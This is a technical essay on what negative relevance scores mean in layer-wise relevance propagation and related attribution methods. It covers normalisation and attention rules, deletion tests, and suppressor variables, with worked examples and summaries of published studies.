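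RMSNorm, a common type of normalisation, divides all features by their root mean square. Suppose two features both have a value of 1, and the output reads only the first. Their root mean square is 1, so the output is also 1. The usual LRP rule treats the divisor as a constant and assigns the features relevances of 1 and 0. The exact gradient also accounts for the fact that increasing either feature increases the divisor, which reduces the output, so gradient times input gives 0.5 and −0.5. These values always add up to zero, because doubling all the features doesn't change the normalised values. If LRP didn't treat the divisor as a constant, every normalisation layer would produce as much negative relevance as positive, whatever the model's output.

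LayerNorm subtracts the average of the features and divides by their standard deviation. Features of 4 and 2 have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1, so they become 1 and −1. If the output is just the first normalized feature, it equals 1, and treating the standard deviation as a constant gives the original features relevances of 2 and −1. The second feature has negative relevance only because it raised the average that LayerNorm subtracted from the first.

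The simpler rule also treats attention weights as constants, so relevance flows only through the information a token passes on, not through the calculation that determined how much attention it got. A token that passes on nothing useful can still lower the score by drawing attention away from the subject of the sentence, but the rule gives it zero relevance.

AttnLRP, a variant for Transformers, also explains the attention weights. Where the model multiplies an attention weight by a value, each factor gets half of the relevance, so the sign stays the same. The signs can change in the next step, where a softmax turns attention scores into weights. As *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* explains, AttnLRP's rule for the softmax is equivalent to gradient times input. Writing $u_i$ for the score of token $i$, $p_i$ for its weight and $R_{p_i}$ for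 the relevance of that weight, this works out as

$$R_{u_i} = u_i\Big(R_{p_i} - p_i\sum_j R_{p_j}\Big)$$

Multiplying by $u_i$ brings back the problem of input coding, now inside the network. Scores of 1 and 0 produce weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the scores receive relevances of 0.27 and 0. Subtracting 2 from both scores leaves the weights unchanged, but the scores' relevances become −0.27 and 0.54. Adding the same vector to all the keys from which the model computes the scores, for example, can produce such a shift without affecting the model's predictions.

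AttnLRP can still be useful for finding important tokens. *A Close Look* tested whether explanations of a verb form identify the verb's subject. For Llama-3.2-1B, one of the two tokens with the highest relevance belonged to the subject in 88% of cases under AttnLRP and 69% under the simpler LRP rules. But the test used only the highest scores, so it doesn't show whether the negative ones were correct.

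### What happens to the sign when scores are combined

A language model represents each token by hundreds or thousands of numbers, and each of them has its own relevance. Researchers usually want one score per token, and the way they combine the numbers can change its sign:

| Relevances within the token | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Sum of positive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5, −4 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
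| +1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +5, −9 | −4 | 14 | 5 |

The ordinary sum can't distinguish the first two tokens, although nearly all of the relevance in the first one cancelled. The sum of positive values can't distinguish the first from the third, which has a negative total.

A good reason to prefer the ordinary sum for gradient-based rules is that the individual numbers in a token's representation usually have no fixed meaning. Suppose the first token is (1, 1) and the gradient is (5, −4), so the relevances are 5 and −4. If we rotate the coordinates so that the token becomes (1.41, 0), and rotate the weights applied to it to match, the model computes the same function but the relevances become 1 and 0. The sum is still 1, while the sum of absolute values has fallen from 9 to 1. Cancellation within a token may therefore come from the choice of coordinates rather than from conflicting evidence in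 the word.

*Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) extends AttnLRP so that a token's position in the text also receives relevance. As in earlier work on Transformers, the final step discards the negative values for both the token and its position and adds up only the positive ones. The resulting scores can rank tokens by importance but can't show that a word counted against the prediction.

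Wang, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner*, drop the sign for a different reason. They train a Transformer to forecast several time series and use AttnLRP to find out which past values influence which later ones. They average the absolute relevance over many examples. If a variable had a relevance of +2 in half of the examples and −2 in the others, its ordinary average would be zero even though it mattered. Absolute values are suited to detecting an influence, but they don't show its direction.

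Other studies keep the sign and define what it refers to. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) investigates why language models make mistakes by applying AttnLRP to the difference between two tokens' logits, such as those of a wrong answer and a plausible alternative. As with image classes, using the difference removes the ambiguity of single logits, but the propagation rules for attention and normalisation still affect the result.

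*A Close Look* also explained differences between logits, here between the singular and plural forms of a verb, and tested the signs directly. In about 29,000 sentences, it counted a token as correct if it was in the subject and had positive relevance, or was outside the subject and had zero or negative relevance. Random scores would be correct 50% of the time. Across six models, the simpler LRP rules reached only 23% to 45%, and AttnLRP 33% to 41%. Most tokens lie outside the subject, so many of them must have had positive relevance.

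*A Close Look* concludes that it is "not adequate" to expect the sign to change at the subject's boundary. The low figures don't prove that the signs are wrong, because other words can also indicate whether a verb should be singular or plural. Gradient times input had the best figures, between 50% and 61%, but in most of the models it was little better than chance at finding the subject.

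## Whether removing negatively scored inputs raises the score

An experiment on the model can test the sign of a word's relevance more directly than sentence structure, which can't settle whether a word outside the subject deserves its sign. If negative relevance is evidence against a class, deleting the most negatively scored inputs should raise that class's score. Under the basic rule, this holds exactly for linear models but isn't guaranteed for deeper networks. In the two-input network with hidden neurons $h_1$ and $h_2$, removing the negatively scored input left the output unchanged.

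### How deletion tests work

Researchers rank the inputs by relevance, remove them one by one and record the model's output after each step. In pixel flipping, they change single pixels, for instance from black to white. In region perturbation, they blur or replace whole patches. In word deletion, they drop words or set their word vectors to zero.

The order of removal determines what a test can show. The table follows the neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3, without its ReLU so that the total can become negative:

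| Order of removal | Start | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most positive first (4, 1, −3) | 2 | −2 | −3 | 0 |
| Most negative first (−3, 1, 4) | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Smallest magnitude first (1, −3, 4) | 2 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Largest magnitude first (4, −3, 1) | 2 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

An experiment tests the prediction on a nearly intact input only if it removes the most negative inputs first. If it removes the most positive inputs first, the negative ones remain until little else is left. The common label "least relevant first" can mean most negative first, if inputs are ranked by signed score, or smallest magnitude first, if they are ranked by absolute value.

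### Deleting words from misclassified documents

Arras, Horn and colleagues (2017), in *What is relevant in a text document?*, tested the negative end directly. They trained convolutional networks to sort newsgroup posts into 20 topics, with about 80% accuracy, and computed each word's relevance with a form of the epsilon rule. They then took the 4,963 test documents with at least 100 words and deleted up to 50 words from each, in three experiments:

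1. In correctly classified documents, they explained the true topic and deleted the most positive words first. Accuracy should fall.
2. In misclassified documents, they explained the true topic and deleted the most negative words first. Accuracy should rise.
3. In misclassified documents, they explained the wrongly predicted topic and deleted the most positive words first. Accuracy should again rise.

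In all three cases, LRP produced a larger change in the expected direction than random deletion or sensitivity analysis. Sensitivity analysis scores words by their squared gradients, which are never negative, so its lowest scores mark words without influence. Deleting those words from misclassified documents helped even less than deleting words at random.

The random baseline matters because accuracy on misclassified documents starts at zero and can only go up, so any damage to the text may correct a few of them. Deleting words by their negative LRP scores clearly corrected more documents than deleting words at random. But the experiment measured accuracy, not the logit that LRP explained. A deletion can correct a document by raising the true topic's logit or by lowering the wrong topic's, and the third experiment suggests that removing support for the wrong topic is also effective. The result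 therefore shows that negative relevance identifies words that hinder correct classification, but not that deleting them raises the explained logit.

### Recurrent networks

*Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis* (Arras, Montavon and colleagues, 2017) repeated the first two experiments with an LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word. The LSTM sorted film reviews into five classes from very negative to very positive. Up to five words were deleted from each of 1,849 sentences, and choosing them by LRP score again had the largest effect, whether the highest-scored or the lowest-scored words were deleted first.

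Arras, Osman and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Recurrent Neural Network Explanations*, measured the difference between the two ends. They used the same LSTM, deleted up to three words per sentence and rescaled the change in accuracy so that random deletion scores 0. A score of 100 corresponds to a ranking obtained by deleting each word on its own and measuring the change in the class's probability.

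| Ranking | Most positive first, correct sentences | Most negative first, misclassified sentences |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, no relevance to gates | 97 | 49 |
| Deleting each word, change in logit | 96 | 50 |
| Gradient times input | 66 | 31 |
| LRP, half the relevance to gates | −3 | 3 |
| Squared gradient | 35 | −18 |

LRP appears only half as good at the negative end, and most of this gap seems to come from explaining a logit instead of a probability. Deleting each word and measuring the logit did no better than LRP, and a single logit leaves out a word's effect on the rival classes.

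The propagation rule matters just as much. An LSTM multiplies its signals by gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that control how much information passes. LRP worked when the gates received no relevance, but was about as good as chance when they received half of it.

### Relative LRP and the pixels near the digit

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, came to the negative end by accident. They wanted to avoid dividing by a neuron's total, which can be close to zero, so they divided by the number of its inputs, $M_k$:

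$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{z_{ik}}{M_k}\,R_k$$

The neuron with contributions of 4, 1 and −3 and a relevance of 2 then passes down 2.67, 0.67 and −2. These values have the same proportions as under the basic rule, but they sum to 1.33 rather than 2. In deeper networks the proportions change too, because the hidden activations no longer cancel. For the two-input network, the rule gives the inputs 0.75 and 0, while the basic rule gives them 2 and −1.

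Nyiri and Gibaru tested several LRP rules by keeping a given percentage of the highest-scoring pixels and setting the rest to black. As they kept more pixels in images of digits on grey backgrounds, accuracy soon passed 95%, fell while they kept between roughly 20% and 80% of the pixels, and then recovered. In a network that distinguished cats from dogs, accuracy rose sharply once they kept more than 80%. They concluded that negatively scored pixels also matter to the decision.

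The digit test used only images that the network had classified correctly, so accuracy had to return to 100% once the images were complete. This recovery therefore doesn't count against the prediction that restoring evidence against the right class should not help. The dip before it may have come from a dark outline that the network never saw in training. Nyiri and Gibaru noticed that negatively scored pixels tend to lie closest to the digit, so they may form such an outline if they stay black while the grey background returns.

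Nyiri and Gibaru also ranked pixels by absolute value, which adds strongly negative ones early. With 5% of the pixels, accuracy exceeded 98% for every digit. At the smallest percentages, however, the absolute ranking did worse than the signed one. Their explanation, for the cats and dogs, is that negative inputs lower the output for the correct class without affecting the other class in the same way. This fits the "evidence against" reading much better than the recovery does. Their ImageNet tests used only absolute values, so the good results there aren't evidence about the sign.

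### Vision transformers and language models

Few recent tests isolate negatively scored inputs. Su and Luo (2026) come close in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, which presents BiCAM, a method for vision transformers that combines gradients with attention and keeps negative scores as well as positive ones. In photographs with several objects, they compared positive regions with the target object and negative regions with the other objects. The overlap, measured as shared area divided by combined area, was 0.37 for positive and 0.26 for negative regions on one dataset, and 0.30 and 0.11 on another. Negative scores thus often fell on the other objects, though location alone doesn't show that those objects lowered the target's score.

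Su and Luo also removed all 196 patches of each image one at a time, in ascending and descending order of score. With the lowest scores removed first, their method's area under the accuracy curve on ImageNet was 0.548, against 0.530 for AGCAM, a method without negative values. On the two datasets with several objects per image, the gap was only 0.003. A curve over all 196 removals mixes opposing patches with merely unimportant ones, so a correct sign hardly raises the area. Su and Luo caution that their negative values describe infinitesimal changes, not the effect of removing a patch.

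*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) also summarises both removal orders in one difference, and reports values of 0.491 and 0.508 for LRP on a model of how cells respond to interventions. Such a difference can be large because of the positively scored inputs alone. Bakish and colleagues report "positive" and "negative" perturbation of vision transformers separately. For the predicted class, their method improved the negative result by 3.97 points on average, but fell slightly behind the baseline in half of the positive tests. A ranking can do well in the negative test, which removes the lowest-scoring patches first, merely because those patches are unimportant, so the gain isn't evidence that negative scores mark patches that oppose the class.

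*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) made a more direct comparison for language models by deleting each token on its own and correlating the change in the predicted logit with the token's relevance. In BERT, an older language model, the correlation on short film reviews was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the simpler rules that treat attention weights as constants. On longer reviews it was about 0.25 for both. LRP therefore predicts the effect of a deletion only loosely, although these figures don't separate negative tokens from positive ones.

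Other studies publish signed scores but test only the positive ones. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) masks all the explained tokens and divides the resulting change in the response's log-probability among them. Relative to this masked reference, a positive score means that a token supports the response, and a negative score means that it opposes it. The paper's deletion tests start with the highest-ranked tokens, and one of its two measures sets negative scores to zero. *Behind the [MASK]* (2026) distinguishes words that support a prediction of dementia from words that oppose it, but its deletion test masks words with high attribution, which should lower the probability.

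Ranking inputs by the absolute value of their scores creates a different problem. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) ranks them this way for models that process images and text, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes a usual test that removes the features of largest magnitude and counts a drop in the prediction as success. In the neuron example, this order removes the −3 input second, which raises the total from −2 to 1. The test counts that rise against the method, even though the score of −3 was correct.

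### Replacement values, unnatural inputs and interactions

Deleting an input means replacing it with another value, and the choice of value can determine whether the score rises or falls. Replacing a dark grey pixel that has a positive weight with black lowers the neuron's total, while replacing it with mid-grey raises the total. A fair test should therefore use the same reference value as the relevance score. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, warn that a mismatch between the two can bias an evaluation.

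Whether removing an input raises the score also depends on whether the score is a logit or a probability. Removing the dog-like ear lowers the "cat" logit but raises the probability of "cat". Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor.

Deletion also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. This was less of a problem in the newsgroup experiments, because the networks received the same zero vector for words outside their vocabulary. In a 2019 toy experiment, Arras and colleagues trained 50 tiny LSTMs to find two numbers in a sequence and subtract the second from the first, so the second number was certain to count against the output. Its LRP relevance had a correlation of −0.99 with its value, but the effect of deleting it had a correlation of only −0.69. Just 25% of the total deletion effect fell on the two numbers that mattered, so a deletion test would have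 counted against correct LRP scores. The training sequences had always contained both numbers, and Arras and colleagues suspect that the networks worked poorly when one was missing.

Some researchers retrain the network after each removal to avoid this, but Cai and colleagues found that negative scores distort the retrained results. Removing the highest-scoring features leaves the negative ones in place, and a new network can learn to recognise the class from them. In their example, removing the 90% of features with the largest absolute scores led to lower accuracy than removing the 90% with the highest signed scores, and 6% lower accuracy than random removal. The negatively scored features evidently carried information about the correct class. An informative feature can still score negatively, for instance if two classes share it and it favours the other class more. Retraining therefore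 tests whether a feature is informative, which doesn't show whether the original network counted it against the class.

Finally, the effect of removing one input can depend on which others are present. The LSTM misclassified the review "it never fails to engage us". It rated "never engages us" as negative and "engages us" as positive, so "fails" can't be judged without "never". You et al. provide indirect evidence that such interactions accumulate when many tokens are deleted. On the longer reviews, they found that the measured effect of deleting each token alone was a poor guide to deleting many in sequence. Ranking tokens by that effect gave a gap of 3.14 between the two removal orders, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for the simpler rules.

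### Why a rise cannot identify opposing evidence

Suppose that none of these problems arises and the score does go up. The input may still have been cancelling noise. In the linear example with inputs $y + e$ and $e$, deleting the second input changes the output from $y$ to $y + e$:

| $y$ | $e$ | Relevance of second input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −3 | 1 | 4 |
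| 1 | −3 | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

The output rises or falls with the noise in that case, always by the amount the relevance predicts. Removing an input typical of a rival class, with a contribution of −3, would also raise the output from 1 to 4.

Starting from misclassified cases, as in the newsgroup experiment, doesn't solve this. Suppose the model subtracts slightly too much, with weights of 1 and −1.1, and classifies by the sign of the output. For $y = 1$ and $e = 12$, the inputs are 13 and 12, and the output is −0.2, which has the wrong sign. The second input has a relevance of −13.2, and deleting it corrects the prediction, although that input contains only noise.

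Averaging over many cases doesn't help either if researchers delete the input only where its relevance is negative, because this selects the cases in which the noise was positive. They learn more by deleting the input in every case, whatever its relevance, and comparing the average change in the score between classes. If the input is pure noise, the average change is the same in every class, but if it is typical of a rival class, deleting it should raise the score more in that class's own examples.

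## Whether an input used only to cancel noise should receive relevance

Researchers disagree about whether a heatmap should show an input that a network uses only to cancel noise, even when that role is known for certain. Such an input, called a suppressor variable, is statistically unrelated to the target but improves predictions by helping to remove noise from other inputs.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding and colleagues, 2023) describes a medical case in which a marker in the body reveals a disease. The marker's normal level differs between the sexes, but the disease is equally common in both. If, for example, the normal level is 2 in women and 5 in men, and the disease raises it by 3, a level of 5 means illness in a woman and health in a man. A model that receives the patient's sex as an input can subtract the normal level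 for that sex, so it gives sex a weight, although sex alone doesn't help to predict the disease. A doctor who sees high relevance for sex may conclude that the disease depends on it or, knowing that it doesn't, may lose trust in a model that works well.

### The association criterion

To prevent such mistakes, Wilming and colleagues propose a minimum requirement, building on the argument of Haufe and colleagues about filters and patterns. An input $X_j$ can be important only if it is statistically associated with the target $Y$:

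$$X_j \text{ is important} \;\Rightarrow\; X_j \not\perp Y$$

An associated input need not receive relevance, because a model may ignore some of the associated inputs. The requirement refers only to the data, so researchers can check it with a statistical test and build artificial datasets in which they know the right answer.

The criterion excludes suppressors but not shortcuts. If most dog photographs in a dataset have a watermark, the watermark is associated with "dog", so it meets the criterion.

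The criterion can also exclude inputs that matter only in combination. Suppose the label depends on whether two inputs have the same sign, as in the XOR problem. If positive and negative values are equally common, each input alone is unrelated to the label, so the criterion excludes both, although together they determine the label. Wilming and colleagues recognised that relationships can cancel in this way but thought such cases rather irrelevant in practice. Yet *XAI-TRIS*, a later benchmark from the same group, includes an XOR task and also accepts features that are associated with the target "by construction". This sensibly includes both XOR inputs, but a researcher with real data doesn't know how the data were constructed.

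### The optimal weight on a suppressor

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out what several explanation methods do in a model small enough to solve exactly. The target $y$ is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the two inputs are

$$x_1 = y + \eta_1, \qquad x_2 = \eta_2$$

The noise terms $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ are Gaussian, with standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$. Only the first input contains the signal. The best possible classifier is linear, with the weights

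$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The fraction $c\,s_1/s_2$ is the slope of the line that best predicts the noise in $x_1$ from $x_2$, so the classifier subtracts the best linear estimate of that noise. The factor $\alpha$ rescales the weights without changing any decision.

With $s_1 = s_2 = 1$ and $c = 0.8$, the weights are 0.78 and −0.62. Using the second input, the suppressor, raises accuracy from 84% to 95%, so a good training procedure will use it. With $c = -0.8$ and noise variances of 1 and 0.15, the suppressor's weight is about twice the informative input's, so looking only at the highest-ranked inputs doesn't filter out suppressors.

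The pattern gives the suppressor exactly zero, because the two parts of its covariance with the output cancel:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_2, f) = \alpha\left(c\,s_1 s_2 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,s_2^2\right) = 0$$

The other methods differ in whether they use this information about the data:

| Method | Suppressor's score | With $s_1 = s_2 = 1$, $c = 0.8$ |
|---|---|---|
| Weight, or gradient | $-\alpha c s_1/s_2$ | −0.62 |
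| Basic rule | $-\alpha (c s_1/s_2)\,x_2$ | −0.62 times $x_2$ |
| Pattern | 0 | 0 |
| PatternAttribution | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel flipping | $\alpha^2 c^2 s_1^2$ | 0.39 |

The entry for the basic rule comes from Wilming and colleagues' general formula for LRP and deep Taylor decomposition, with the root point set to zero. In deep Taylor decomposition, the noise-cancelling input's score depends on the root point, and the root point that PatternAttribution learns makes that score zero.

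Shapley values divide a prediction among the inputs by averaging the effect of adding each one over every order in which they could be added. One version takes the data into account by filling in missing inputs using their correlations with the known ones, but it still gives a nonzero score to the suppressor, the input used only to cancel noise.

For pixel flipping, Wilming and colleagues set an input's weight to zero and measured how much the average squared error grew. Removing the suppressor raises the error by 0.39 in the example, and removing the informative input raises it by 1.12. They conclude that deletion tests can't show that an explanation is correct, because suppressors score as important in these tests. A defender of the tests could reply that the model does get worse without the suppressor.

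### Simulated images and the discarded sign

Wilming and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated 8-by-8-pixel images. The signal and the distractor were in the same corners as in the earlier simulation by Haufe and colleagues, and all pixels also had correlated noise. For each of five signal strengths, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and trained linear classifiers. Any relevance in the upper right corner counts as an error, because nothing there is related to the class.

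At the highest signal strength, the classifiers, the pattern, PatternNet and PatternAttribution were all almost perfect. Deep Taylor decomposition and LRP, with either the basic rule or the alpha-beta rule at (2, 1), achieved only moderate scores. LRP gave much more relevance to the upper right corner, which contained only the distractor, than to the lower left corner, which contained only the signal.

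The success of the pattern methods needs some qualification because the correct answer in this benchmark was the same for every image. For a linear model, PatternAttribution also produces the same map for every image, apart from scaling by the score. Wilming and colleagues noticed that the maps for single images barely resembled those images, and suspected that the maps mostly reflected statistics of the whole training set.

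The benchmark doesn't test what negative relevance means, because Wilming and colleagues took the absolute value of every map before scoring it. A relevance of +3 in the upper right corner counted as the same error as −3. The results therefore show that LRP assigns relevance to suppressors, but not that its negative values are more likely than its positive ones to come from cancelled noise.

Discarding the sign may also have made LRP look worse than necessary. To compare methods across a whole dataset, they averaged the absolute values over all images. In the two-feature model with $c = 0.8$, the basic rule gives these averages:

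| Average relevance | Informative input | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute values, either class | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Signed values, $y = 1$ | 0.78 | 0 |
| Signed values, $y = -1$ | −0.78 | 0 |

The suppressor's relevance is positive as often as it is negative, whatever the class, so the signed values average to zero, while the absolute values can't cancel. In any linear model, the difference between the two classes' average signed relevances is the weight times the difference between the input's class averages. For the optimal classifier, this difference in relevance is proportional to the result of PatternAttribution. The signed relevances of many images are therefore enough to identify a suppressor, even though those of a single image are not.

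### Nonlinear problems

*XAI-TRIS* extended these tests to networks with several layers. The networks had to recognise T- or L-shaped block figures in images of 64 by 64 pixels, with 40,000 images for each combination of task and background. In two tasks, each class had its own figure at a fixed position. In another, the figure's position and rotation varied. In the XOR task, every image contained both figures, and the class depended on whether they had the same sign. The backgrounds were independent noise, smoothed noise or photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels share noise, so pixels just outside a figure can serve as suppressors for those inside it.

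The 16 explanation methods, including LRP, mostly scored similarly within a task but varied widely between tasks, and no method was best overall. Most scores fell when the background was smoothed noise. An edge-detecting filter with no access to the network then beat nearly every method in the XOR task and the task with moving figures. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did best in the XOR task, where both figures appeared in the same places in every image, which makes their patterns easy to learn. They did worse when the figure moved. These scores also used absolute values, so they don't test the sign either.

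*XAI-TRIS* adjusted the strength of the signal separately for each background so that the networks would be accurate enough, which weakens the comparison between backgrounds. For the moving figures, the signal's share was 0.575 with independent noise and 0.375 with smoothed noise. Explanations may have been worse with smoothed noise partly because the figures were fainter.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) removed this difference in one experiment by fixing the signal's share in the XOR task at 0.2 and gradually replacing independent noise with smoothed noise. The existing methods still got worse, which makes suppression a more convincing explanation. The scores of the paper's own method, PatternLocal, remained stable.

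### PatternLocal and its XOR example

PatternLocal applies the step from filter to pattern in the neighbourhood of a single input:

1. Fit a linear model to the network's behaviour near the input. LIME, a widely used explanation method, already does this. The weights $w$ of the linear model can include suppressors.
2. Take the training examples, giving more weight to those near the input, and measure how each feature varies with the linear model's output $\tilde y = w^\top x$.

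The result is

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\Pi(x, \tilde y)}{\mathrm{Var}_\Pi(\tilde y) + \lambda}$$

where $\Pi$ indicates the weighting by distance and $\lambda$ stabilises the estimate.

Gjølbye and colleagues illustrate the method with three inputs. Two signals, $s_1$ and $s_2$, determine the label, which is the sign of their product. A disturbance $d$ affects all the inputs:

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d$$

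An optimal classifier reconstructs the product as $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$. Its gradient is $(s_2,\; s_1,\; s_1 - s_2)$, so the suppressor $x_3$ nearly always has some influence. If $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 2$, for example, the gradient is (2, 1, −1). The covariance of $x_3$ with the local linear output is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_3, \tilde y) = \sigma_d^2\,(w_1 - w_2 + w_3)$$

where $\sigma_d^2$ is the variance of the disturbance. Since $2 - 1 - 1 = 0$, the suppressor gets zero, and the pattern is proportional to (2, 1, 0). In a simulation with 2,500 samples, PatternLocal's attribution to $x_3$ was also almost zero.

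The derivation assumes that the inputs have the same covariances in the neighbourhood as in the whole dataset, but weighting examples by distance changes them. If the signals and the disturbance all have a variance of 1, and the weighting is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, the pattern in this example is proportional to (0.92, 0.58, −0.17), so the suppressor's score is negative again. A very wide neighbourhood removes the negative score, while a very narrow one reproduces the gradient, so choosing the width means compromising between describing the local behaviour and removing suppressors.

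On the *XAI-TRIS* images, PatternLocal clearly beat the other methods in the XOR task and with moving figures, except that edge filters matched or beat it when the moving figures had a smoothed background. Gjølbye and colleagues did not compare it with LRP or deep Taylor decomposition. They tuned the methods' settings on images with known correct answers, which a user with real data doesn't have. PatternLocal had more settings to tune than its competitors, some of which had none.

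A second benchmark used brain scans with artificial lesions. The table gives two error measures, and lower is better for both. Transport error measures how much attribution would have to be moved, and how far, to put it all on the lesions. Misplaced share is the proportion of attribution outside the lesions.

| Method | Transport error, all scores | Transport error, scores above 0.9 | Misplaced share, all scores | Misplaced share, scores above 0.9 |
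|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatternLocal | 0.166 | 0.102 | 0.969 | 0.827 |
| LIME | 0.171 | 0.196 | 0.971 | 0.976 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.101 | 0.166 | 0.894 | 0.538 |

PatternLocal has the lowest transport error only when the comparison keeps just the highest scores. Even then, 83% of its attribution lies outside the lesions, against 54% for Integrated Gradients, although the 54% figure varies greatly between images. Gjølbye and colleagues blame the coarse image regions that PatternLocal used here, but their claim that it consistently outperforms existing methods doesn't fit these results. Both measures again ignore the sign of the scores.

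### Removing the correlations before training

A suppressor is useful only because its noise is correlated with the noise in another input. In *The effect of whitening on explanation performance*, Clark, Karastoyanov and colleagues (2026) therefore asked whether removing correlations from the data before training would improve explanations. Whitening is a linear transformation that makes inputs uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. They combined five transformations, four of them forms of whitening, with 16 explanation methods on a small version of the *XAI-TRIS* images.

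Three of the transformations brought the average scores for smoothed backgrounds close to those for independent noise, but the improvement varied between explanation methods. The transformations aren't a general solution, because in the two-feature model the optimal classifier still gives the second feature a nonzero weight after four of the five. These four transformations mix the inputs, so the new features no longer correspond exactly to the old ones.

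Only partial regression, which replaces each input with the part that the others can't predict, reduced the second weight to zero. Yet it was among the least effective transformations in the image tests. Its success in the small model is also less impressive than it looks. Partial regression replaces the first input with

$$x_1 - \frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}\,x_2$$

which is the optimal classifier's own calculation, apart from scale. The suppressor has a weight of zero because the preprocessing has already subtracted it. An explanation of the whole system, from the raw measurements to the decision, would still have to include it.

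### High relevance without either justification

An input may also receive high relevance simply because it is conspicuous. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to distinguish 4,800 photographs of cats from 4,800 of dogs, using three versions of the dataset. In one version, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark. In another, half of each did, so the watermark contained no information about the class, but detecting it could help a network remove its effect on the image of the animal beneath. The third version had no watermarks.

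The first group of networks learned the shortcut. Their AUROC (a measure of classification quality where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.92 on images with the same bias, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes. Networks trained on balanced watermarks scored about 0.89 on both sets of images.

Clark and colleagues compared five methods, including the epsilon and alpha-beta rules. If relevance reflected what the networks had learned, the watermark should have received much more of it when it had been linked to the class during training. But that difference in training explained at most 3% of the variation in the relative importance of the watermarked area, while the presence or absence of a watermark in the test image explained more than 45%. Even networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it substantial relevance, and the heatmaps resembled the output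 of an edge detector.

This is strong evidence against using the amount of relevance in an area to diagnose a shortcut, but weaker evidence against using signed relevance, because Clark and colleagues also took absolute values. Two watermark pixels with relevances of +3 and −3 have the same total magnitude as two with +3 and +3, but only the second pair raises the score overall. The signed total might therefore distinguish a network that uses the watermark from one that largely cancels it.

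Relevance on an unfamiliar watermark may also be correct. For the networks trained without watermarks, AUROC fell from 0.90 on clean images to 0.87 when half of the images in each class had a watermark. The watermark therefore affected their outputs, even though they had not learned to use it.

### The case for showing suppressors

The association criterion excludes some inputs that a model depends on. In the earlier example with inputs of 4 and 3, the noise-only input's relevance of −3 matched the 3 that the model subtracted. A map of the model's calculation should include that subtraction even if it only removes noise.

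Suppose the sensor for $x_2$ in the two-feature model with $c = 0.8$ breaks and returns random values with the usual spread. The classifier now adds noise instead of removing it, and its accuracy falls from 95% to 78%, below the 84% it could achieve with the first input alone. An engineer who relied on the pattern would have looked for the fault elsewhere, because the pattern assigns zero to $x_2$.

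Someone checking whether a medical model uses a patient's sex has a similar problem. The model in the disease example does use it, so a score of zero for sex would mislead them about the model, even though the score would be correct about the disease.

The pattern can also mislead in the opposite direction. If a third input measures $y$ with some noise of its own and the model gives it a weight of zero, its pattern entry is still positive because the input rises with the model's output. A method that only reports associations could therefore highlight an input that the model ignores.

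Wilming and colleagues accept that knowing which inputs influence a model can be useful, for instance in debugging. Their objection, which is also made against deletion tests, is that changing a suppressor without changing the input it corrects creates combinations that don't occur in the data. An explanation based on these combinations may poorly describe how the model behaves in normal use. The objection is fair when such changes are used to predict everyday behaviour, but a broken sensor can produce these unusual combinations in practice.

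### Which purposes need which answer

One side asks which inputs the model uses in its calculation, and the other asks which inputs are associated with the target. A relevance of −3 for a suppressor can be correct for the first question, while the correct answer to the second is zero. The two answers are compatible, provided the person reading the heatmap knows which question it answers.

For scientific discovery, it is usually better to start with whether an input is associated with the target. A laboratory trying to locate a brain process should not assign relevance to an electrode that records only the heartbeat, even if its classifier uses that signal to cancel noise. But if the laboratory wants to know which electrodes it can remove without making the classifier worse, it has to count the heartbeat electrode as important.

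Finding a shortcut requires both answers, because a shortcut is a feature that the model uses and that is associated with the class in the training data. Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the inputs that pass both tests. For a linear model, PatternAttribution does roughly this, though it would still miss the broken sensor. Its score is zero if either the weight or the pattern entry is zero.

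Neither kind of map contains the information needed for recourse, meaning advice on how a person could obtain a different decision. Wilming and colleagues calculated the smallest change that reverses the classifier's decision in their two-feature model. This change always involves the suppressor if the noise is correlated. With the earlier settings, a case at (−1, 0) reaches the decision boundary at about (−0.39, −0.49), so both inputs have to change. They warn that a reader could wrongly conclude that the suppressor is correlated with the decision or even influences it. The warning about correlation is justified, but the suppressor does influence the decision, because changing $x_2$ alone changes the output.

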